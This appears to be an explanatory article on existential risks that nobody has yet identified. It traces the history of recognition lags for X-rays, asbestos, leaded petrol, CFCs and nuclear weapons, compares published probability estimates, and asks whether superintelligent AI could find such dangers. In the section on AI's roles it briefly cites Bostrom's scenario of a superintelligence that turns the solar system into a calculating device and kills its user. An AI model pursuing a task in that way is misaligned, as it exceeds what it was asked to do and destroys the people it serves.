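# Existential risks humanity may fail to foresee, and whether a superintelligent AI would find them

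## What is an unidentified existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Lists of such risks usually include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human control. An unidentified existential risk is one that nobody has yet described well enough to investigate or act on. A list written in 1900 would have lacked nearly all of today's entries, which is the most obvious reason to suspect that today's lists are incomplete too.

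In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined the term "existential risk" by sorting dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom therefore leaves out a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole could recover from either.

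Toby Ord, another philosopher, gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, notes that this covers extinction, a collapse without recovery and a dystopia without escape. What counts as "potential" is open to dispute. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, traces Bostrom's definition partly to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. On that view, humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it survived but never outgrew those limits, though many people would disagree. Extinction and unrecoverable collapse count under either philosopher's definition, and the worry about unidentified risks requires only those two outcomes.

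A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, excludes AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in a single domain. Under the report's definition, a superintelligence would also reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

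American readers may meet the word "superintelligence" in another sense. Since September 2026, federal agencies have been under orders to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order keeps the old statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it would include a program that suggests films.

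### What it takes to identify a danger

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because he says a risk exists whenever people must give a bad outcome some probability, given what they know. An unidentified risk is the reverse case, a real danger that nobody has included by name in an estimate.

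An unidentified risk is different from an unprecedented one. Pablo and Leo point out in *Unprecedented risks*, an entry in the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum wiki, that every existential risk is unprecedented. Nuclear war on a scale that could end civilisation has never happened, yet researchers have studied it for decades.

An unidentified danger is also different from a known danger with uncertain odds. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers price "known unknowns", such as damage to a reactor core or excess deaths in a pandemic, well enough to stay profitable. But they failed to price risks they had not considered at all, including the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the way COVID-19 led to claims for cyber losses and interrupted business.

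Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, defines unknown unknowns as future contingencies that lack a description in advance, and cites COVID-19 as a reminder of them. The insurance study classes pandemic deaths as known unknowns and only the pandemic's knock-on effects as unknown unknowns. The two disagree mostly about how much detail a description needs. Many people had predicted a pandemic by 2019, but few had predicted how this one would affect the insurance business. For practical purposes, a description is detailed enough if somebody could use it to investigate the danger or act on it. "A future technology may destroy us" could well be true, but it is too vague for a laboratory to know what to test or a government to know what to regulate.

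Full identification takes four steps:

1. Someone conceives of the danger.
2. Someone describes a mechanism, meaning the way in which the cause would produce the harm.
3. Evidence supports the mechanism.
4. The relevant experts accept it.

The danger from asteroids and comets went through all four, and Beard and Torres recount most of this history. Early in the nineteenth century, Lord Byron reportedly worried that a comet would one day destroy humanity. A convincing mechanism came only in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing dust into the stratosphere, which blocked sunlight and crippled photosynthesis. Their evidence was a thin layer of iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. Acceptance was slow. Since at least the 1850s, the dominant view had been that mass extinctions were illusions produced by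 gaps in the fossil record, and the question was still open in the late 1980s. Most of the doubters were persuaded after 1990, some 170 years after Byron, when researchers recognised the Chicxulub crater in Mexico as an impact crater.

People can fail to identify a danger at any of these steps. For most of history they could hardly take the first, because they had no idea of human extinction as a natural event. Beard and Torres give several reasons for this. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that certain elephant-like bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Before Darwin, most scientists also placed humans outside the natural order. Religion supplied the accounts of how the world would end, and in these humanity generally survived in some form. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill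 everyone was the slow running down of the universe.

Novelists often imagined a catastrophe without a workable mechanism for it. A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* (1863) expects the world to end when an immense overheated boiler blows it up, and H. G. Wells wrote of atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). Wells turned out to be closer to the truth, but a reader in 1914 had little basis for judging which idea was more plausible.

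Other dangers have a mechanism but lack evidence, and some may be stuck at this step because they are not real. For example, Bostrom describes the speculation that a particle accelerator might tip space into a lower energy state, starting a bubble of destruction that would spread at the speed of light. The physics is clear enough in theory, but cosmic rays already collide at far higher energies than the accelerators of the time could reach, and those collisions have not destroyed the universe.

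### Four ways to miss a danger

Some dangers are possible today, but nobody has thought of them. Nobody can give a current example, but chlorofluorocarbons are a past one. Manufacturers filled refrigerators with these gases from the 1930s, and until the 1970s no one had worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. The damage was endurable on Bostrom's scale, so the case shows how a danger can go unforeseen but is not an example of an existential risk. A better search at the time might have found the danger, since the chemicals were already in the air.

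Searching the present world is less useful for finding dangers that only a future technology will make possible. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice, created a mousepox strain that killed all the unprotected mice and half of the vaccinated ones. A biologist in 1930 could have examined every laboratory on Earth without finding that hazard, because nobody could yet engineer a virus. Still, people can sometimes anticipate such dangers. In his 1863 essay *Darwin Amongst the Machines*, written long before the first computer, Samuel Butler imagined a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. However, it took more than a century for anyone to turn that idea into something engineers could study.

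A third kind of gap is an unknown mechanism inside a known category. People had feared since 1945 that nuclear war might end humanity, but only in the early 1980s did scientists describe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun. Such a category looks complete because its name is already on the list of risks. Bostrom makes the same point about physics experiments. Physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so his main concern is that an experiment might go wrong in some undiscovered way that is more realistic than the specific disasters he describes.

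Finally, someone may describe a danger and be dismissed. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Other nuclear scientists dismissed the possibility of ever getting energy from the atom, according to the EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk*. The first atomic bombs were built little more than a decade later.

Szilard already had the idea and the mechanism, so other inventive physicists would only have proposed it again. He lacked a demonstration, which had to wait for the discovery of fission in 1938, and colleagues willing to take a strange proposal seriously in the meantime. A dismissed danger is not strictly an unidentified one, since somebody has described it well enough to investigate, but it leaves people just as unprotected. It also needs a different remedy. Listing more possible hazards doesn't help when nobody believes in one that is already on the list, but an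 experiment might, or a messenger whom the experts trust.

Experts should still dismiss some ideas. The EA Forum entry says that most of the ideas people laugh at now will probably remain laughable. The fear that the atmosphere would burn was vivid and had a stated mechanism, but physicists were right to reject it, and they did the calculation first. Having done the calculation is a better sign of a sound dismissal than the verdict alone, because right and wrong rejections look much the same until the facts come in.

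### The blank entry on the list

Writers on human extinction have allowed for unidentified dangers for at least thirty years. The philosopher John Leslie did so in *The End of the World* (1996). A review in Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), reproduces his list of risks. The list has separate groups for natural and man-made disasters, and both end with the entry "Something-we-know-not-what". Leslie could say little about it except that it would be a nasty surprise, as the Antarctic ozone hole had been. A few of his other entries are nearly as vague, such as the "essentially unpredictable breakdown of a complex system" and a disaster from some unspecified technology, "perhaps just agricultural", on which human survival had come to depend.

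Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a catch-all category, "Something unforeseen", because he thought it would be foolish to feel confident of having imagined every significant risk. His list of sudden extinction scenarios runs roughly from most to least probable, and this category comes seventh, behind nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence but ahead of natural disease and asteroids. He offered the order only as a starting point for discussion. The category excludes supernovae and supervolcanoes, since Bostrom had thought of them and judged them too unlikely to list.

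Ord kept the same distinction in 2020 and assigned probabilities to the risks. According to MichaelA, Ord separates "other" man-made risks that have been named, such as nanotechnology or microbes brought back from other planets, from "unforeseen" ones that have not, and he considers the unforeseen group more probable than nuclear war. Unlike Leslie, who left a blank entry for natural disasters, Ord includes no natural risks among his unforeseen ones. He argues that natural extinction risk per century must be very low, partly because humanity has survived it for so long. That record is evidence against a high risk from any natural cause, named or not, but there is no such record for new technologies.

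A catch-all probability is the probability someone assigns to "something not on the list." It can affect how much a society spends on general preparedness, but it gives no information about where to look for the risk.

### Three roles for AI

AI is a possible source of danger. In Bostrom's example, the makers of a superintelligence ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, lists AI with nuclear weapons and engineered biology as a human-made threat. This danger has therefore been identified, at least in outline. Whether AI poses other dangers that nobody has described is a separate question.

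AI also accelerates other technologies, including dangerous ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that human-level AI may lead to a series of transformative changes rather than a single upheaval, as AI produces breakthroughs across many sciences. Any hazards hidden in those breakthroughs would also arrive sooner, even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted. Perfect obedience would therefore not reduce the danger from faster technological progress, though it would remove much of the danger from AI itself.

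AI may also find dangers, but many people hope it will do more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats, giving nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change as examples. People have already identified those threats. An AI would have to find an unidentified threat before it could solve it.

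AI has begun to find unknown dangers in at least one field, software. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which AI discovered and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more. An attacker could exploit the same flaws, so a system that finds dangers can also be a source of them. Software flaws are also easier to search for than existential risks, because a program can test a suspected flaw in seconds, while nobody can run an experiment to see whether something would cause human extinction. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and there may be dangers that no mind could identify in advance.

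## How well has humanity foreseen the dangers of its own technologies?

Historians can work out how long people took to notice past dangers, and how long they then took to act, even though nobody can count the dangers still unidentified. The recognition lag is the time from a technology's first use to wide expert acceptance that it is dangerous. The response lag is the time from that acceptance to effective protection. A good source for both is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), in which specialists recount the history of fourteen hazards. The agency, an EU body, published a second volume in 2013. Together they cover X-rays, asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), among other hazards.

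### X-rays

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895 and publicised them by sending prominent scientists a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. Injuries followed within months. As Lambert recounts in *Radiation*, Thomas Edison and others noted damage to eyes and skin in 1896. The physicist Elihu Thomson deliberately held his little finger in the beam over several days, injured it severely and warned others to be careful. Edison's assistant, Clarence Dally, lost an arm to radiation burns and died in 1904.

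Nobody had to imagine the danger of X-rays, because they were already injuring people. Some doctors blamed the injuries on static electricity or unusually sensitive patients, and at least one writer denied that X-rays had any ill effects. Sensible advice was available from the start. In 1896, Wolfram Fuchs was telling people in Chicago to keep exposures short, according to Malone's paper on radiation protection. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use the smallest possible exposure, and he warned against X-raying pregnant women. Most doctors took little notice of this advice.

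The German Radiological Society issued voluntary radiation protection rules in 1913. An international congress of radiologists set up a protection committee in 1928, which is a reasonable date for wide acceptance of the danger. Britain had no binding radiation regulations until 1961, and shoe shops were still using X-ray machines to fit children's shoes in the 1940s and 1950s.

The cancer risk from radiation took longer to recognise than the risk of burns. According to Lambert, the dose limits scientists proposed in the 1920s covered only immediate injuries, apparently because nobody realised that cancer could follow years later. By 1934 researchers had collected reports of more than 200 radiologists who had died of cancers probably caused by radiation. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays in pregnancy to childhood leukaemia, half a century after Rollins warned against the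 same procedure on other grounds. Experts did not generally accept her finding until the 1970s.

### Asbestos

Asbestos mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg note in *Asbestos* that officials ignored her report but never refuted it. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

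The first health study of asbestos workers appeared in 1930. Two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 workers and found the lung disease asbestosis in about a quarter. The rate was 66% among those with at least twenty years in the job and zero among those with less than four. The study probably underestimated the disease, because it left out workers who had already quit through ill health. Regulations followed in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them in 37 years. The historian Bartrip cautions in *Too little too late* that recognition of the hazard is hard to date. The conventional view puts it in the mid to late 1920s, so 1930 is approximately right.

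In 1930 nobody had suspected that asbestos could also cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The disease appears on average about forty years after first exposure, and a few months' exposure can be enough to cause it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases and traced 45 of them to asbestos. Some of the victims had played on mine waste as children. Most experts accepted the link by 1964, but Britain's ban on all asbestos did not take effect until 1999.

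Gee and Greenberg describe a trap they call the "latency lacuna". Suppose a factory cleans up its air in 1931. The lung cancers that doctors see there in 1950 come from the dust of the 1920s, so the company can reply that conditions have improved since. It will take another twenty years to learn whether the new conditions are safe, and by then they will have changed again. Murray offered this kind of reassurance in 1906, and others were still offering it at the end of the century. Gee encountered a related mistake when he visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser. Workers told him about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, overlooking those who had died of asbestos disease.

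### Leaded petrol

People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. American doctors had diagnosed lead poisoning in children by 1887, according to *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded petrol. The argument over lead in petrol was therefore about whether the amount in exhaust fumes could hurt anyone.

In 1924, accidents at refineries making the lead additive for petrol left workers "dying from violent insanity", according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. At a one-day hearing in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would harm public health. Needleman and Gee date the start of its wide sale to the same year in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The companies chose lead even though an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts had judged it cleaner.

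For decades afterwards, nearly all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. They maintained that the lead in people's bodies was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that it was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Countries began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Europe completed most of its phase-out between 1998 and 2005, and nearly all countries had followed by 2012. The review *Lead in petrol* (1990) describes annual American surveys, starting in 1976, in which the lead in people's blood fell closely in step with the lead in petrol.

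### CFCs

Of the four, CFCs are the best example of real ignorance. Companies sold them from the 1930s as safe replacements for more hazardous gases, and at ground level they were safe. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* points out that nobody appraising them considered how they would behave in the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy a great many ozone molecules.

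A few countries restricted CFCs in spray cans during the 1970s. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The 1974 hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone had predicted a slow, worldwide thinning, so the ozone hole surprised even people who already believed in the danger. The discovery was also lucky, because the measurements came from a general research programme that began long before anyone worried about CFCs.

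Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it came into force in 1989. In March 1989, ministers in Brussels accepted that CFC production had to stop altogether. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the outcome.

The European Environment Agency argues that some warning signs about CFCs were already available in 1930. CFCs were new to nature, broke down very slowly and would spread everywhere, so any harm they did would take many years to undo. These signs might have justified monitoring the atmosphere, although they did not suggest that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

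### The lags compared

| Danger | First use | First credible warning | Wide acceptance | Effective action | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (injuries) | 1895 | 1896 | 1928 | 1961, UK regulations | 33 years | 33 years |
| Asbestos (asbestosis) | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 1999, UK ban | 51 years | 69 years |
| Asbestos (mesothelioma) | 1879 | 1960 | 1964 | 1999, UK ban | 85 years | 35 years |
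| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1925 | about 1975 | 2005, European phase-out | about 50 years | about 30 years |
| CFCs | about 1930 | 1974 | about 1987 | 1989, Montreal Protocol in force | about 57 years | about 2 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. If the German rules of 1913 count as wide acceptance, the recognition lag for X-rays falls to 18 years and the response lag rises to 48. If the asbestos regulations of 1931 count as effective, the response lag for asbestos falls to one year, though two prosecutions in 37 years suggest they were not. The total time from first use to protection is less debatable than how it divides into lags. It runs from about 60 years for CFCs to 120 for asbestos.

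For unidentified risks, the time before the first credible warning matters most, because a credible warning describes the danger well enough to investigate. That period lasted 81 years for mesothelioma, 44 for CFCs, 19 for asbestosis, one for X-ray injuries and zero for leaded petrol. In three of the five cases, most of the recognition lag came after the warning.

The European Environment Agency drew a similar conclusion from its first fourteen cases. Decision-makers often had adequate information well before they acted, and it took years or decades, sometimes more than a century, to deal with a problem after it was identified. According to the preface to the 2001 volume, a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. The agency also separates "institutional ignorance", where somebody in society has the knowledge but the decision-makers do not, from "societal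 ignorance", where nobody has it. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance, while societal ignorance calls for research and for technologies that people can change or abandon if something goes wrong.

Sometimes ignorance persisted because nobody had investigated. Vets first identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in British cattle in 1986. The government kept citing the lack of evidence that it was dangerous, even though crucial experiments had not begun. In other cases, experts were confident of something false. The second volume describes Minamata in Japan, where a chemical company discharged methylmercury into a bay and people ate the fish. Doctors at first missed the damage to unborn children because the medical consensus was that the poison could not cross the placenta.

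### Nuclear weapons

The designers of nuclear weapons knew they were building something dangerous, so measuring how long people took to recognize the danger of the weapon as a whole would mean little. But the designers did not always know how it could do more damage than they intended.

Physicists on the wartime bomb project did examine whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. The physicists concluded that a fission bomb would not start such a fire. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a report that also considered the much hotter thermonuclear bombs then being planned. A nuclear fire can spread only if the heated air produces energy faster than it loses it. The three men assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as physics allows, and found that the air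 would still lose energy faster, mainly as radiation. They nevertheless recommended further work.

In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), an essay on dangerous technologies, describes their mistake. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to absorb neutrons and yield tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They had expected lithium-7 to do nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, which made more tritium and so a much larger explosion. The unexpected 9 megatons equaled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. Fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and killed a disputed number.

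Nielsen is glad that the physicists got the lithium reaction wrong and the calculation about atmospheric nitrogen right, rather than the reverse. The nitrogen calculation had a margin of safety built into its assumptions, whereas the yield estimate was supposed to be accurate, so it would be too harsh to conclude that their calculations were only 50% reliable. Still, the physicists were outstanding scientists working on what they understood best, and they overlooked a reaction in a material they had put into the bomb themselves.

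Nuclear winter went unnoticed for much longer. Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated in 1982 how much sunlight the smoke from fires in a nuclear war might block. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the effect on climate in 1983 and predicted that temperatures far inland would drop well below freezing, even in summer. Later models gave a range of results, some much milder, and scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

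By then 37 years had passed since Hiroshima, and the two superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads. Scientists had known all along that bombed cities burn and that volcanic eruptions could cool the climate by putting particles into the stratosphere. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences had published a study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war that covered dust and damage to the ozone layer but neglected smoke. This failure is more worrying than Castle Bravo because a single test exposed the lithium mistake, whereas a mistake about nuclear winter might have come to light only after a war.

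### A list drawn up in 1930

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the risks in his book.

This is surely correct for nuclear weapons. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction a year later. The scientists would probably have left out climate change too. Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, but he expected people to benefit from the warming. They might have done somewhat better on biology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned "bacteriological methods of warfare", so an astute committee could have listed germ weapons, though not engineered viruses. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* had shown robots exterminating humanity, but a committee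 of eminent scientists would almost certainly not have put that danger on an official list.

Borrowing from novels and plays might have made the list longer, but it would not have supplied the missing science. A committee today would also lack some of the relevant science, and it could not measure how much.

### Warnings that came early

Biologists have twice warned of dangers at a much earlier stage. Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into bacteria that live in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after another scientist objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in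 California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976.

Binding guidelines came about four years after the technique was first used, compared with 66 years for X-rays. However, the feared accidents never happened, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or there may have been little to prevent. The scientists were clearly right to discuss the danger before thousands of laboratories took up the technique.

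The second alarm concerned mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove, and living things generally use only one. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely of molecules in the opposite form. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so the defences of people, animals and plants might fail against mirror bacteria. The group thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. Some of its members had hoped to build mirror cells themselves but had changed their minds.

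Discussion continued in 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar and at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Few scientists now defend making a complete mirror organism. They disagree more about the steps toward one, because separate mirror molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. The warning is the clearest case of experts describing a severe danger before anyone could cause it. It was less prompt than it seems, though, because scientists had been discussing mirror cells for years and some people had pointed out the hazard more than a decade earlier, with little effect.

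### False alarms

Foreseeing dangers well also means not raising false alarms. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature for cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that was not real. Hansen and Tickner present the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second *Late lessons* volume.

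They found 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four. They counted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence" (67–95%), that the danger did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain. For another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the other cases, regulators had not acted, or critics had considered only part of the danger.

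The four were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the swine flu campaign of 1976. That year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, and one died. Experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and 40 million people received the vaccine before the campaign stopped. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but others feared that distribution would then take too long.

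Four out of 88 is too low as an estimate of how often warnings are wrong. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The two conditions also lower the count. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. Excluding it is fair in a study of regulation, but it leaves out a mistaken warning. "High confidence" that something is harmless is also very hard to reach. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, for example, had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

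The sample is also unusual, because most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics looking for excessive regulation. If about a third of even these cases were real dangers, such critics are not a reliable guide to which warnings to ignore. Nobody has a complete list of warnings, so the proportion that are false remains unknown.

### Scoring deliberate searches

A fairer test would take a set of predictions written in advance and check them all. Horizon scans, which are systematic searches for emerging issues, make this possible. In 2009, a group of conservation experts chose 15 little-known issues that might significantly affect the world's biodiversity. *Ten Years On*, a 2019 review, found widespread effects from five of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, moderate effects from six, and little effect from one. The other three had not emerged.

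That is 11 out of 15 with at least moderate effects, a good result for issues that few people were discussing in 2009. But the same group did both the scan and the review, and it judged the issues partly by how much attention they had received in journals and the news. An issue can attract attention without doing much harm. The review also covered only the issues the group had chosen, so it did not count the important developments of the decade that the group had missed. That number matters more for unidentified dangers, because a list of 15 real problems can still omit the worst one.

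Researchers have also begun to scan for threats of global catastrophe. *What could go wrong?*, Existential Crunch's review of lists of such threats, describes a 2024 scan in which 32 scientists proposed 96 neglected threats and narrowed them to 15. The scan is too recent to judge its accuracy. Many of the 15 combine familiar dangers, such as AI in nuclear weapons systems, or the failure of food supplies after several shocks at once. This is probably inevitable, since the participants could only propose threats they could describe.

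### How far the record can be trusted

The European Environment Agency asked its authors to judge past decisions in the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This guards against blaming people in hindsight for not knowing what nobody could have known. But the agency still chose the cases knowing how they had ended. The first volume includes asbestos because it killed people, and leaves out the many materials that turned out to be harmless. Readers therefore cannot use these histories to estimate how likely a new technology is to be dangerous.

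Hindsight biases the lags in the other direction, because the table can include only dangers that somebody has recognised. A historian compiling it in 1960 would have left out CFCs, which had been in use for thirty years, because no one knew they were harmful. Any danger still unnoticed today is missing for the same reason, so the true average lag is longer than the known cases suggest.

A more serious limitation is that X-rays, asbestos and leaded petrol never threatened humanity's survival, though they injured or killed very large numbers of people. CFCs came closer, since they could have damaged the ozone layer over the whole planet. Experts may well search harder when extinction is at stake, as the physicists did in 1946. But smaller disasters also produced the evidence that finally persuaded people. Merewether and Price could examine workers who were already ill, and Farman's group could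 measure the ozone loss while there was still time to stop it. Some existential dangers might give similar early signs, but others, like nuclear winter, would give none until the damage was under way, so people would have to find them by calculation alone.

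## How likely is a catastrophe from a danger nobody has named?

Nobody can calculate the odds of an unknown danger, but people have published guesses. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives unforeseen human-made risks a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) gives "unknown consequences" a 1 in 1,000 chance, so Ord's figure is about 33 times higher.

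### How the estimates were reached

Ord reached his figure by judgement, without a formula. He says that each number in his table could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the unforeseen risks between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found this range surprisingly narrow, and thought that even after years of research a person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude. According to *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020), Ord did not go higher because he expects humanity to have stronger protections by the time the technologies behind these risks arrive.

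Pamlin and Armstrong distinguish two levels of harm. An "infinite impact" is the end of human life or a collapse without recovery. The "infinite threshold" is a lower level, at which society becomes so unstable that an infinite impact could follow. They estimate a 5% chance that unknown consequences will reach the threshold within a century, and a 0.1% chance that they will cause an infinite impact. By these estimates, about one in fifty such crises would lead to an infinite impact. Pamlin and Armstrong describe their figures as experts' best guesses and hope that others will improve on them.

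Pamlin and Armstrong's category is wider than Ord's. It includes dangers that people have named but consider far-fetched, such as a pollutant that sterilises everyone, computer games so addictive that players die rather than stop, and hostile aliens who notice our signals. Ord counts aliens among his "other" risks, which have a separate probability of 1 in 50. A like-for-like comparison would therefore widen the gap. Pamlin and Armstrong thank Ord for his input, so the estimates differ even though they had consulted him.

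| Danger | 2015 estimate (Pamlin, Armstrong) | 2020 estimate (Ord) |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcano | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change | 0.01% (over 200 years) | 0.1% |
| Engineered organisms | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| AI | 0–10% | 10% |
| Unknown or unforeseen | 0.1% | 3.3% |

The estimates in the two columns are close only for asteroids, which astronomers can count. But in both columns, the estimate for unknown risks is higher than the one for nuclear war, 20 times as high in 2015 and 33 times as high in 2020. The disagreement is more about how dangerous the century is overall than about unidentified risks in particular.

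These were the only two numerical estimates that MichaelA, who keeps a database of such figures, knew of when commenting on Dickens's essay in 2020. Asking more people might not settle much, because forecasters disagree just as widely about named dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes its figures for engineered pandemics from specialists and from "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. During a coming period of heightened danger, the annual chance of extinction from such a pandemic is 0.0002% on the superforecasters' figures and 0.0228%, about a hundred times as high, on the specialists'.

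### Working backwards from the total

Another approach is to estimate the total risk of extinction without considering any particular cause, then subtract the risk from known causes. Pablo Stafforini points out in a comment on Dickens's essay that the remaining risk must come from unknown causes.

The doomsday argument, which John Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter developed, is one way to estimate the total risk of extinction. Suppose you are equally likely to be any of the humans who will ever live. Roughly 110 billion people have been born so far, and about 13 billion more will be born in the next century at the present rate. If humanity ended after those births, you would be among the last 11% or so of all humans. The chance of being that late is also about 11%, so on this argument that is the chance of extinction within a century.

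Subtracting the known risks from 11% doesn't give a reliable estimate of the unknown risk. Ord's named risks add up to about 16%, partly because he includes catastrophes that leave people alive, so nothing would be left for unknown risks. Much lower estimates of the named risks would leave nearly all of the 11%. Many people also reject the doomsday argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong.

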